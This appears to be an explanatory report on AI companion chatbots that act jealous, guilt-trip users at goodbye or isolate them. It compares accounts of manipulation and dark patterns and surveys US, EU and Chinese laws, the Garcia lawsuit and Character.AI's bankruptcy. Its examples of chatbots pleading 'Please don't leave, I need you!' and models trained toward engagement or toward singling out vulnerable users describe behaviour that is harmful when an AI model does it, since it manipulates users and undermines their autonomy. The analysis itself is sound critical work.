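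*Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026) defines dark patterns as deceptive or manipulative design choices that may undermine users' autonomy or well-being. Under this definition, a design can be a dark pattern without evidence that the company gained from it. The paper's taxonomy, made for the American nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology, takes 37 patterns from earlier research on websites, games and other technology and explains how each could appear in a chatbot. It therefore describes what can go wrong, with some real examples, but doesn't measure how often it does.

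Jealousy has no entry of its own, and the nearest is "playacting", or pretending to have memories, feelings or experiences. This covers almost everything a companion does, including telling the user that it enjoyed a film. Joshi and colleagues accept that some users want playacting, and object mainly to apps that make it the default.

They are much stricter about chatbots that use shame or guilt to influence a decision. One of their examples is an app called Cute AI, whose chatbot begged a user to stay and not to "leave cruelly". They count playing on emotions among the few patterns designers should avoid entirely, whereas they consider many others harmful only in combination.

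One pattern they hadn't yet seen in chatbots is making users pay to keep something they already have. The quarrels on BIMOBIMO come close, because the woman who bought extra messages to win her companion back was paying to get back what she had before the argument.

Chen and Hiniker's category, the relationship-based deceptive pattern, is narrower because it covers only designs that exploit people's impulse to build and tend relationships. *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*, by Hiniker, Chen and colleagues, divides it into seven types: baiting users into arguments, isolating them from other people, soliciting care, manufacturing intimacy, endless coaxing, excessive validation and gaslighting. A jealous companion can combine the first three in one message, such as "You'd rather be with Sam. You never loved me. Please stay tonight."

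The category helps explain why users answer such a message. Between people, denying a false accusation or comforting a hurt partner can save a relationship. Users bring the same habits to chatbots, and each denial or kind word is another message sent in the app.

The category's limits are less clear. Hiniker and colleagues' examples of isolation include a chatbot's offer to "listen and support you" and a Character.AI character's complaint that parents "always get in the way and ruin the fun!" The complaint disparages the user's family, but the offer could come from any friend. The curiosity hook, which kept people in the chat longest in the goodbye experiments, barely fits the category, because even a stranger can make someone curious.

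### How the four cases come out

None of these researchers ruled on exactly these cases, so the table applies their definitions as they stand.

| Definition | Company writes the jealousy | Guilt appeal at goodbye | User picks a jealous character | Nobody wrote the jealousy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Yes, if the company hides its purpose | Usually no | No | No |
| Faulty beliefs, desires or emotions | Yes, if the company wants users to feel real guilt | Yes | No, while it stays a story | No |
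| Careless influence | Yes | Yes | Possibly, but it may be harmless | Yes, if the company only wanted longer chats |
| Carroll and colleagues' definition | Unclear | Only if training rewarded it and users can't see how it works | No | Possibly, if training rewarded it |
| Dark pattern, as Rauh's team uses the term | Yes, if the company gains and users lose | Yes, if the company gains | Not by itself | Yes, if the company gains and users lose |
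| Dark pattern in the 37-part taxonomy | Yes, if it plays on guilt | Yes | No, if opting out is easy | Yes, if it plays on guilt |
| Relationship-based deceptive pattern | Yes, if it serves the product and not the user | Yes | Not by itself | Yes, if it serves the product and not the user |

The definitions agree most about Rowan, the jealous boyfriend the user picked. He behaves as the user asked, in a story the user wanted.

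When a company writes the girlfriend character, most judgments about her jealousy depend on why the company made her jealous. It may have wanted a livelier character, or it may have noticed that jealous characters get more replies. The lines about jealousy in Ani's leaked prompt don't show which reason xAI had, if either.

The guilt appeal gets the most consistent condemnation, with the hidden-influence account as the main exception. On Noggle's account, it is worse than what Janice's father did. He really would have worried, so he was telling her something true. When a companion writes "I waited for you all day", that isn't true. The company knows this, so it can't think that the user ought to feel guilty for the wait.

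### Can influence be hidden when the user knows it is a machine?

Companies can fairly say that their users know they are talking to a chatbot. In a podcast by Karpas, Michal Luria, one of the taxonomy's three authors, agreed that very few people fail to realise this, but said that knowing it doesn't change how our brains respond.

The podcast compares companions to the Tamagotchi, a toy from 1996 with a digital creature that died if its owner didn't feed it. Children and adults knew the creature wasn't alive and looked after it anyway. The sociologist Sherry Turkle said such machines press our "Darwinian buttons".

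The Tamagotchi shows that people can care for something they know is a machine, but not that encouraging such care is always manipulative. Looking after the creature was the whole game, and anyone could see how it worked. The maker also earned nothing extra when a child got up at midnight to feed it, whereas a companion app that shows adverts can earn more from a midnight chat.

A user who knows that Rowan is a machine may still not know

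- that somebody wrote or trained the jealousy into him,
- that the purpose was to keep people chatting, or
- that the app shows more of it to people who respond well to it.

Most users probably realise that an app is designed to keep them using it, just as shoppers know why there are sweets beside the till. If the app sent a sulky reply to one user and a cheerful one to another, they would be much less likely to guess, because each user sees only one version. This influence would be hidden in Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's sense, however often a banner reminded users that they were talking to an AI.

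People notice a guilt appeal. If De Freitas is right that they don't notice how the curiosity hook influences them, then "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" counts as manipulation under the hidden-influence account and "Please don't leave, I need you!" does not, which is the opposite of what many people would expect.

Defenders of the account reply that if you know somebody is making you feel guilty, you can consider that when you decide, as you would anything else. If you still can't resist, that person has coerced you. If you could have resisted and didn't, you made your own decision for a bad reason. They conclude that neither case is manipulation, because nobody made the decision for you, though it may be wrong for other reasons.

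The reply leaves out a common experience. Somebody may think, "This is silly, it's a program," and stay another ten minutes because leaving feels cruel. The chatbot hasn't forced them, and they don't regard its pleading as a reason to stay. The feeling changes what they do but not what they think they should do. Klenk gives a similar example of Zaire, a marketing expert who didn't plan to have children. As she turns 30, she recognises that advertisers are targeting her with baby products, and she starts to have doubts anyway.

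Klenk also objects that if manipulation must stay hidden, it stops being manipulation once the victim notices it. Two people could receive the same message from the same app for the same purpose, and only the one who hadn't read about the tactic would count as manipulated. This view could also encourage people to teach users to spot manipulation and leave the companies alone. The hidden-influence account could avoid the objection by including failed attempts to hide an influence, but Klenk points out that its proponents chose to require success.

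### Does a manipulative message have to work?

Klenk defines manipulation by what the manipulator does, so a guilt appeal is manipulative even if the user dismisses it and closes the app. A company can therefore be at fault for trying to manipulate users even if hardly anyone gives in. Klenk leaves open the separate question of what it takes for a person to have been manipulated.

The difference matters for claims about harm. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum think the deepest harm of online manipulation is to people's autonomy, roughly their ability to run their own lives. Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, reply that researchers have to test whether people who encounter manipulative technology lose autonomy, because argument alone can't establish it.

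The evidence so far gives some support to their caution. The woman with the jealous Character.AI companion still went to see her boyfriend, and most people who wrote back in the goodbye experiments repeated that they were leaving. One can therefore reasonably call the messages manipulative and still doubt that they usually control users' decisions.

### Can a model manipulate anyone, or only its maker?

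A language model may have no intentions. The hidden-influence account requires someone to hide the influence on purpose, and Noggle's requires someone to have a view about what the user should feel. If a model can do neither, only people and companies can manipulate users, with the model as their tool.

Manipulation is easier to judge when the company writes the character, because the same party can both intend the jealousy and profit from it. It is harder to judge on a platform like Character.AI, where a stranger may have made the character jealous because it suited the story. The stranger intended the jealousy but earns nothing when another user chats for an extra hour. The company may earn something from that hour, but it has probably never looked at that character, which is one of millions.

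When nobody wrote the jealousy into a chatbot, the company's aim helps show whether it is manipulative. Microsoft wanted Bing to answer search queries and gained nothing obvious when the chatbot told a reporter that his marriage was loveless, so that looks like a malfunction. But a company that trains its companion chatbot to get as many replies as possible is trying to make people stay through whatever the chatbot writes, and doesn't care whether it gives them reasons to. On Klenk's definition, that company acts manipulatively even if nobody there has thought about jealousy.

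Not everyone will accept that a company can manipulate people in a way it never imagined, but a company can't claim ignorance for long. Suppose a café owner's dog begs at the tables without being taught to, and customers who feel sorry for it order more sausages. At first the begging is just the dog's habit. Once the owner notices the extra sales and brings the dog in every day because of them, the begging is part of how the café makes money.

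Joshi and colleagues take a similar view of chatbots. They accept that dark patterns can emerge from a model without anyone intending them, and that attempts to remove them can fail. But companies choose the training data, the system prompt and which behaviour to reward in training, and some platforms show patterns that others don't. Hiniker and colleagues likewise expect new relationship-based patterns to appear as by-products when companies train models to increase revenue without checking the psychological effects.

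Carroll's "as if" definition allows for manipulation by the model itself, but it requires more than the behavior of a thermostat, which acts as if it wanted a warm room. If a companion switched from sulking to flattery when sulking wasn't working, always with the effect of keeping the user in the chat, that would be good evidence of intent in Carroll's sense. It would also matter whether the habit disappeared when training stopped rewarding long conversations.

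Nobody seems to have shown this for jealousy. The closest evidence is an experiment by Williams and colleagues in which a model learned to single out vulnerable simulated users.

Klenk also raises the possibility that all of a machine's influence is careless, because if it can't understand reasons, it can't aim to reveal them. In 2021, he pointed out that most AI systems couldn't even grasp cause and effect. The argument is weaker now that language models can explain their advice in detail, although people still dispute whether a model can care about doing so. The argument would also make everything a chatbot writes manipulative, so the word would no longer distinguish "Have fun with Sam" from "Sam again? That's twice this month."

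The dark-pattern definitions are more useful to a designer because they depend on the effect on users. A designer can use them to identify and remove a guilt appeal without first deciding whether a model has intentions.

### Does choosing a jealous character cover what it does later?

The best argument for allowing jealous characters is that adults choose them. Someone who picks a character called "possessive boyfriend" can hardly complain that it acts possessive, just as someone who chooses to see a horror film can't complain that it was frightening.

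But the user has to know what they are choosing, and a persona description that mentions jealousy may include no warning about the app's notifications or message limits.

Users must also be able to change their minds, and the simplest way to do that in a chat is to leave. A jealous scene in the middle of a story is part of what the user asked for, but pressure at goodbye is a special problem because it makes it harder for them to withdraw consent.

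Fans of possessive characters can fairly object that a rule against all clingy goodbyes would spoil a story they understand perfectly well. They want a yandere to say "You're not going anywhere," and they think one who says "Sleep well, see you tomorrow" is badly written.

An app could deal with much of this by distinguishing between the user's character leaving a scene and the user leaving the chat. Rowan can block the door when the user's character tries to walk out of the flat, but when the user is going to bed, the app can end the role-play and say goodnight. "I should go" could mean either, so the app would also need a clear way to pause the story, such as a button that makes the character stop at once.

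The app could also ask users whether they want clingy goodbyes. Someone who says yes is a bit like a runner who pays a trainer to shout "Don't you dare stop!" The shouting may well be careless influence in Klenk's sense, because it gives the runner no new reasons to keep going, but it serves a goal the runner chose. The comparison fails if the app makes more money the longer users stay and won't let them leave.

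Joshi and colleagues recommend something close to this. They want role-play and simulated emotion to be opt-in and easy to turn off, with reminders that they are fictional. They also advise against guilt or simulated distress as a default response when users try to leave, which would still let users ask for these responses.

Even a simple control can be uncomfortable to use. Hiniker and colleagues interviewed a user whose companion would suddenly say things like "Don't abandon me" in the middle of a cheerful chat. Sometimes the user comforted her, and sometimes they pressed the button for a new reply. The button let them refuse the guilt appeal, but pressing it made them feel bad, as if they had erased or ignored what she said.

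### Is a jealous line in a story aimed at the user?

A company could argue that Rowan is a fictional character whose jealous accusations are aimed at the partner the user is playing, not at the user. In the same way, an actor playing Othello who rages at Desdemona isn't accusing anyone in the audience.

This is a good defence when the whole scene is invented. If the user makes up a rival called Sam for Rowan to duel, nobody's real life is involved. The user may feel real fear or excitement, but people read novels for that too. On Noggle's account, these emotions don't have to be faulty, because it is normal for a story to move us.

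The defence is much weaker when Sam is the user's real friend and they really are having dinner on Friday. Rowan is still a character, but the user isn't playing a part when they mention their plans, and Sam will eat alone if the user cancels. Rowan's jealousy is then directed at a real person about their own life, and no longer only at a character in a story.

Between these extremes, a fictional quarrel can still do real harm. The woman whose Maoxiang companion played a jealous professor had to keep defending herself over a classmate who was probably invented. If the exchange was fiction, the chatbot didn't lie about the classmate, but the app may still have used a quarrel she hadn't asked for to keep her typing.

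A label saying that the character's emotions are fictional would help users who are unsure, but it would do less for most users, who already know. It would be more useful for the app to check whether a rival is real before the character gets jealous. Users could mark certain people as outside the story, or the character could treat a friend as real unless the user says otherwise. Rowan could then be as jealous of an invented classmate as the user likes, and still tell the user to have fun with Sam.

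## What do laws, regulators and courts say about it?

Several laws now restrict chatbots that guilt-trip users, isolate them or pressure them to stay, but hardly any mention jealousy. Most of these laws protect only children. Adults usually get a label saying they are talking to software. The European Union's ban on manipulative AI also covers adults, but it applies only when the manipulation causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

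No court seems to have decided whether a jealous message breaks any of these rules. The best-known lawsuit involved a possessive character but ended in a settlement.

| Rule | Start date | What it does about guilt, isolation or leaving | Whom that part protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | February 2025 | Bans manipulation that causes or is likely to cause significant harm | Everyone |
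| New York, Article 47 | November 2025 | Nothing directly | – |
| California, SB 243 | January 2026 | Nothing directly, apart from break reminders | Minors |
| Washington, HB 2225 | January 2027 | Restricts guilt appeals at goodbye and messages that isolate users | Minors |
| New York, S9051-B | January 2027 | Bans emotional appeals and encouraging users to isolate themselves | Minors, and anyone whose age the company hasn't checked |
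| California, SB 1119 | July 2027 for the main duties, in the June 2026 version | Restricts discouraging breaks | Children |
| China's draft rules | Draft of December 2025 | Bans emotional manipulation and obstructing a user's exit | Everyone |

### Labels and reminders

New York was the first state to regulate companion chatbots. Its law took effect on 5 November 2025 and is summarised in Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State*. The law requires companies to have a protocol for users in crisis and to remind users every three hours that they are talking to an AI.

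The California Legislature followed with *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025). *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes the duties that the 2025 bill imposes. A company must disclose that its companion is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human. If the company knows a user is a minor, it must always tell them the companion is artificial and remind them every three hours to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000.

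Neither law stops Rowan from complaining about Sam. Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) points out that California's law lacks the stronger limits on manipulative engagement that Washington and Oregon adopted.

Other states have copied the reminders with small differences. According to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026), Colorado, Georgia and Iowa require them every three hours for all users, while Idaho and Nebraska require them only for minors. Karpas reported in August 2026 that most state bills focus on disclosure rather than manipulative design.

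Most users already know they are talking to software, so a label saying so would have done little to help someone like the woman who kept swearing her love to her Maoxiang companion.

### Washington's list of forbidden techniques

Washington's law comes closest to banning the exit messages in the Harvard audit. Governor Bob Ferguson signed it on 24 March 2026, according to Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* (2026).

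Under Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), companies must take "reasonable measures" to keep "manipulative engagement techniques" away from minors. The list of techniques includes:

- simulating "emotional distress, loneliness, guilt, or abandonment" when a user wants to end a conversation, cut down or delete their account;
- output designed to promote isolation from family or friends;
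- imitating a romantic partner;
- prompting the user to come back for companionship;
- statements designed to discourage breaks; and
- asking for purchases that the chatbot presents as necessary to keep the relationship going.

"Please don't leave, I need you!" clearly belongs under the first item. The curiosity hook, "Before you go, I want to say one more thing", kept people in the chat longest in the goodbye experiments, but it isn't on the list, so a lawyer would have to argue that it discourages breaks.

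The rule on purchases has a similar gap. It wouldn't cover the quarrels on BIMOBIMO, where the charge came from the app's message limit, not from a request by the companion.

These duties apply if the company knows a user is a minor or if it aims the chatbot at minors. A company that runs a general companion app therefore has a reason not to find out its users' ages.

Washington's law treats a violation as an unfair or deceptive business practice, and individuals can sue. Axios' *Washington to require AI labels and set limits on chatbots* (2026) reports that critics wanted to leave enforcement to state regulators, because private lawsuits could leave companies unsure what the standards are. That worry is reasonable for a phrase like "designed to promote isolation". But a family can read messages on a teenager's phone that a state official may never learn of.

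Oregon passed a similar law the same month. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026).

### New York's wider ban

New York's second law, signed on 28 October 2026, covers almost any generative AI that holds an ongoing conversation, so it applies to ChatGPT as well as Replika. New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists twelve "unsafe" features that companies may not offer to minors. They include output that

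- suggests the chatbot is a real or fictional character that "experiences human emotions",
- implies that it has a personal relationship with the user,
- makes "emotional appeals", or
- encourages the user to isolate themselves.

Jealousy isn't on the list, but it's hard to write a jealous message that avoids the first three items. The word "fictional" also means that a company can't defend Rowan's behavior toward a 15-year-old user by saying that Rowan is a character in a story.

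Another item bars the chatbot from using personal matters the user mentioned more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session, so Rowan could no longer bring up last month's dinner with Sam.

In *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, Brinsa (2026) reports that the sponsor's memo describes chatbots that simulate sadness when young users cast them aside, which makes the users feel guilty and keeps them chatting. So the legislators had guilt appeals in mind, though their ban is much broader.

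The law also affects adults who refuse an age check, since they will get the same restricted chatbot as a child. A company may offer the twelve features only after using an approved method to establish that the user isn't a minor. Under the law's interim rules, a user's own statement that they are over 18 isn't enough.

The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and ask a court to order the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it.

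The ban's breadth is also its main problem. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, said that several categories are vague or undefined, which makes it unclear where ordinary conversation ends and prohibited behaviour begins (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). A homework chatbot that writes "I like your second paragraph best" might be offering a personal opinion, which the law also bans. The attorney general can issue regulations, which will probably determine how much ordinary conversation the law allows.

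### California's second law

California added stricter rules for children with *Senate Bill No. 1119* (2026), which Governor Gavin Newsom approved on 10 September. The committee's analysis describes the 25 June version of the bill, which legislators then amended again, so some details may have changed.

The June version requires companies to prevent chatbots from discouraging a child from taking breaks, suggesting that the child needs to return often, or claiming to be conscious. By default, a child may spend at most one hour on a conversation and two hours a day in total, and only a parent can change those limits. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) confirms that the bills Newsom signed limit chatbot sessions.

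A time limit has an advantage over a list of forbidden messages, because nobody has to decide whether a remark was manipulative. But a one-hour limit wouldn't restrict what Rowan wrote during the hour, so he could still sulk about Sam until it ended.

California law already defines a dark pattern as an interface with "the substantial effect of subverting or impairing user autonomy". That wording could describe a guilt appeal, but the June version uses the term only for designs that keep people from using the required settings and controls. Forty-two attorneys general went further in a letter to several AI developers, which classed "manipulating users to increase retention" as a dark pattern. The letter shows how they might argue a case, but it doesn't bind a court.

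### Why most of the bans stop at 18

*AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by the Virginia legislature's technology commission (JCOTS), counted about 100 chatbot bills in 2026 and found that 16 states had passed one by the end of July. According to the report, several states wrote their rules for minors because a White House executive order discouraged states from passing burdensome AI laws but made an exception for child safety.

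The First Amendment is also a reason to be careful, because it protects the right to receive speech as well as the right to speak. An adult who wants a yandere could argue that a ban denies them a story they have a right to read. JCOTS thinks it is too early to say whether companies or users will challenge the state laws on these grounds.

But the age limit doesn't fit the evidence well. The three women who described jealous or controlling companions to Chen and Hiniker were 20 or 21. Washington's limits on manipulation would have protected them only if the app was aimed at minors, and New York's only if the company hadn't checked their ages. JCOTS itself found documented harm among both adults and minors.

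An Illinois bill, SB 3262, would bar "simulated distress for retention", meaning unsolicited messages of loneliness, guilt or abandonment when a user wants to leave. It would make an exception for adult users who have specifically configured the product that way. Illinois wasn't among the states that MultiState listed in June 2026 as having passed a companion chatbot law.

JCOTS similarly recommends a "friction-free exit" for users of all ages in Virginia, with no manipulative features that make leaving harder than staying. Romantic functions would be off until an account holder turned them on.

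Congress hasn't passed a chatbot law. The GUARD Act would ban minors from using AI companions. The KIDS Act, which had passed the House by August 2026, would require disclosures, crisis resources and break reminders for minors. According to summaries by Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), neither bill would restrict guilt appeals aimed at adults.

### The European Union's harm threshold

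Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" if four other conditions are met.

1. The technique has the aim or the effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour.
2. It does so by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. They make a decision that they wouldn't otherwise have made.
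4. This causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, "significant harm" to them or somebody else.

A second ban, with the same harm threshold, covers systems that exploit a person's vulnerability because of age, disability or social or economic situation. Loneliness by itself isn't on that list. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The European Commission published non-binding guidelines in February 2025 that treat psychological harm as a kind of significant harm. One of their examples is a companionship app that uses emotional cues to make people attached to it, leading to addiction-like behaviour and a risk of suicide. Under the guidelines, small harms can also add up, so the harm may no longer be trivial when a companion chatbot repeatedly makes a user feel guilty for saying goodbye.

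Even so, the threshold for significant harm is high. A regulator could use the goodbye experiments to show that guilt appeals change people's behaviour, but would struggle to argue that an extra half-minute of chat meets it. Stronger evidence would have to come from people's long relationships with chatbots.

Ordinary consumer law may be easier to use. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive forbids aggressive practices, including undue influence, that significantly impair consumers' freedom of choice and lead them to make a "transactional decision" they otherwise wouldn't. Under the Commission's 2021 guidance, continuing to use a service is such a decision, so a companion app that pressured users into staying could break the rule even if it didn't harm their health. It isn't clear that regulators have tested this interpretation on a companion app.

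The planned Digital Fairness Act could settle the question. The European Commission has said it wants to address dark patterns and addictive design, and its work programme scheduled a proposal for the end of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text before it could take effect.

### Italy's action against Replika

The best-known European action against a companion app relied on data protection law. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Replika's developer, Luka, to stop processing Italian users' data. Replika had no real age check, and the Garante warned that an app that affects people's moods could put children and emotionally fragile users at greater risk. In 2025, the Garante fined Luka €5 million for using people's data without a proper legal basis and failing to verify ages.

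The Garante never had to decide whether Replika manipulated anyone. Privacy law let it act quickly against an app that held intimate conversations with users without checking their ages, but a company can correct privacy faults without making the character less clingy.

### China's draft rules on human-like AI

The Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for human-like interactive AI in December 2025. They address this subject more directly than most Western laws do, and they cover adults.

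The draft forbids emotional manipulation that damages users' mental health, and services that damage their relationships with other people. Companies may not design services to replace social contact, control users psychologically or make them dependent. The app must prompt users to take a break after two hours of continuous use.

The draft also requires emotional companions to offer an easy way to leave and to stop promptly when the user asks, whether through a button or in words. A character who answers "goodnight" with "You're leaving already?" could therefore put the company in breach, even though the remark is mild.

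Regulators often change drafts, so the final rules for companies such as Maoxiang's owner may be worded differently. The ban on damaging relationships is also vague. Read literally, it would cover a chatbot that tells a user to leave a violent boyfriend, which a sensible regulator wouldn't want to punish.

### The Federal Trade Commission and the states

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025. It sent orders to Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI, but not to Replika's developer. The orders asked how the companies test their chatbots' safety and limit harm to children and teenagers. They also asked how the companies make money from engagement, so the answers could show whether any of them measured the effect of clingy messages.

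For its inquiry, the FTC used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. JCOTS mentions no findings in its August 2026 account of the inquiry.

Several states have sued chatbot companies. Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026, alleging that it used deceptive, addictive design to hook minors. Pennsylvania sued in May over a character, Emilie, that presented itself as a doctor of psychiatry. In October, eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws, according to Levy. These cases concern child safety, addictive design or deception in general, and none depends on a chatbot acting jealous.

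### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intimate conversations on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google in federal court in Florida that October.

The character he was closest to was based on Daenerys Targaryen, a queen in *Game of Thrones*. According to messages in the court papers, she told him she loved him and asked him to stay faithful and not to entertain the romantic or sexual interest of other women, which is possessive behaviour towards a child. In their last exchange, he told her he could come home to her, and she urged him to do so.

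Garcia alleged that the company had designed a defective product, failed to warn families about it, acted negligently and used deceptive business practices. She said it had made its characters seem human to hook children and had done too little to shield them from sexual content. Jealousy was not the main focus of her complaint. The company denied responsibility.

Character.AI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment protected the conversations just as it protects films and video games. On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the claims. She accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, because the company hadn't explained why words strung together by a language model should count as speech.

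She also let the product liability claims continue where they concerned defects in the app, such as missing age checks, rather than the ideas expressed in it. That distinction could matter a great deal for jealous characters, because the request to be faithful looks like expression, while software that sends jealous notifications at dinnertime looks more like product design. Courts may find the two hard to separate, since the notification consists of the character's words.

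The ruling only allowed the case to go ahead. In January 2026 the parties, along with families in several other cases, told the court they had agreed to settle. They didn't publish the terms. No jury decided whether the chatbot contributed to Sewell's death, and no appeal court reviewed the ruling on speech. The case is therefore weak evidence that possessive messages cause harm, but it showed companies that such a lawsuit could survive an early attempt to dismiss it.

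### Character.AI's age ban and bankruptcy

On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. Until then, it limited their chats, initially to two hours a day. Teenagers could still use other features, such as making stories and videos.

A year later, Character.ai filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its reorganisation or sale. A court notice reproduced in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) shows that it filed in Delaware on 12 October 2026, as case 26-11603. CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026) gives the day as Tuesday, the 13th, but the court notice is the more reliable source.

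Character.AI has given different explanations for its failure. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), it blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company had more than $50 million in debt and attributed its failure to high development costs.

Character.ai was still running in early December. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the brand, apps and AI models with a bid of over $32 million. Disney won certain legal claims and a non-exclusive licence to some of the technology for $20 million. The court had scheduled a hearing on both sales for 7 and 8 December.

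The sale of Character.ai would transfer users' accounts, characters and chat histories to the new owner. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026) reports that 42 attorneys general opposed the sale over children's privacy, and that by their count 2.1 million of more than 21 million American accounts belonged to minors. *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) describes nine conditions that 39 states and the District of Columbia wanted for the data. The company says it will not transfer the accounts of under-18s, though it could still transfer the account of a teenager who had passed as an adult.

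If the court approves, the sale should close around 31 December. The Washington and New York laws take effect on 1 January, so the new owner would have to apply them to millions of personas that other people wrote.

### "Why are you with him and not me?"

Suppose Rowan's app sends this message to a user's phone while she is at dinner with Sam. The message is similar to the notification that the woman with the jealous Character.AI companion remembered receiving. The table applies the Washington and New York laws as they will stand in January 2027, and the EU's as it stands now, assuming in each case that the user is in the jurisdiction that law covers.

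| User | Washington | New York | EU, Article 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, age checked | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed unless significant harm is likely |
| Adult, age not checked | Allowed, unless the app is aimed at minors | Probably illegal | Same as above |
| 15-year-old, age known | Probably illegal if the company took no reasonable measures | Probably illegal | Harm is easier to argue, but still necessary |

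In Washington, the rule on guilt wouldn't apply even to the 15-year-old, because it covers only displays of distress in response to a user's wish to end the conversation, use the chatbot less or delete the account. She has expressed none of these wishes and has just gone to dinner. The rule on isolation might apply, but her lawyer would have to show that somebody designed the message to separate her from Sam. The simplest argument is that Rowan breaks the rule against imitating a romantic partner, though a cheerful "Have fun with Sam, darling" would break it too.

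New York's law is easier to apply because it doesn't require proof of motive or harm. The question suggests that Rowan has feelings, implies a relationship and makes an emotional appeal, so it probably falls into three forbidden categories. The law doesn't protect verified adults, however often they receive the message.

To apply the EU's ban, a regulator would first have to look at what the user did after getting the message. If she ignored it and carried on with her meal, the message didn't distort her behaviour and the ban doesn't apply. The case would be much stronger if the app sent similar messages every evening for a year, and she stopped seeing Sam and her other friends and became depressed. The regulator would still need evidence that the messages caused this, probably from her chat logs and the company's own tests.
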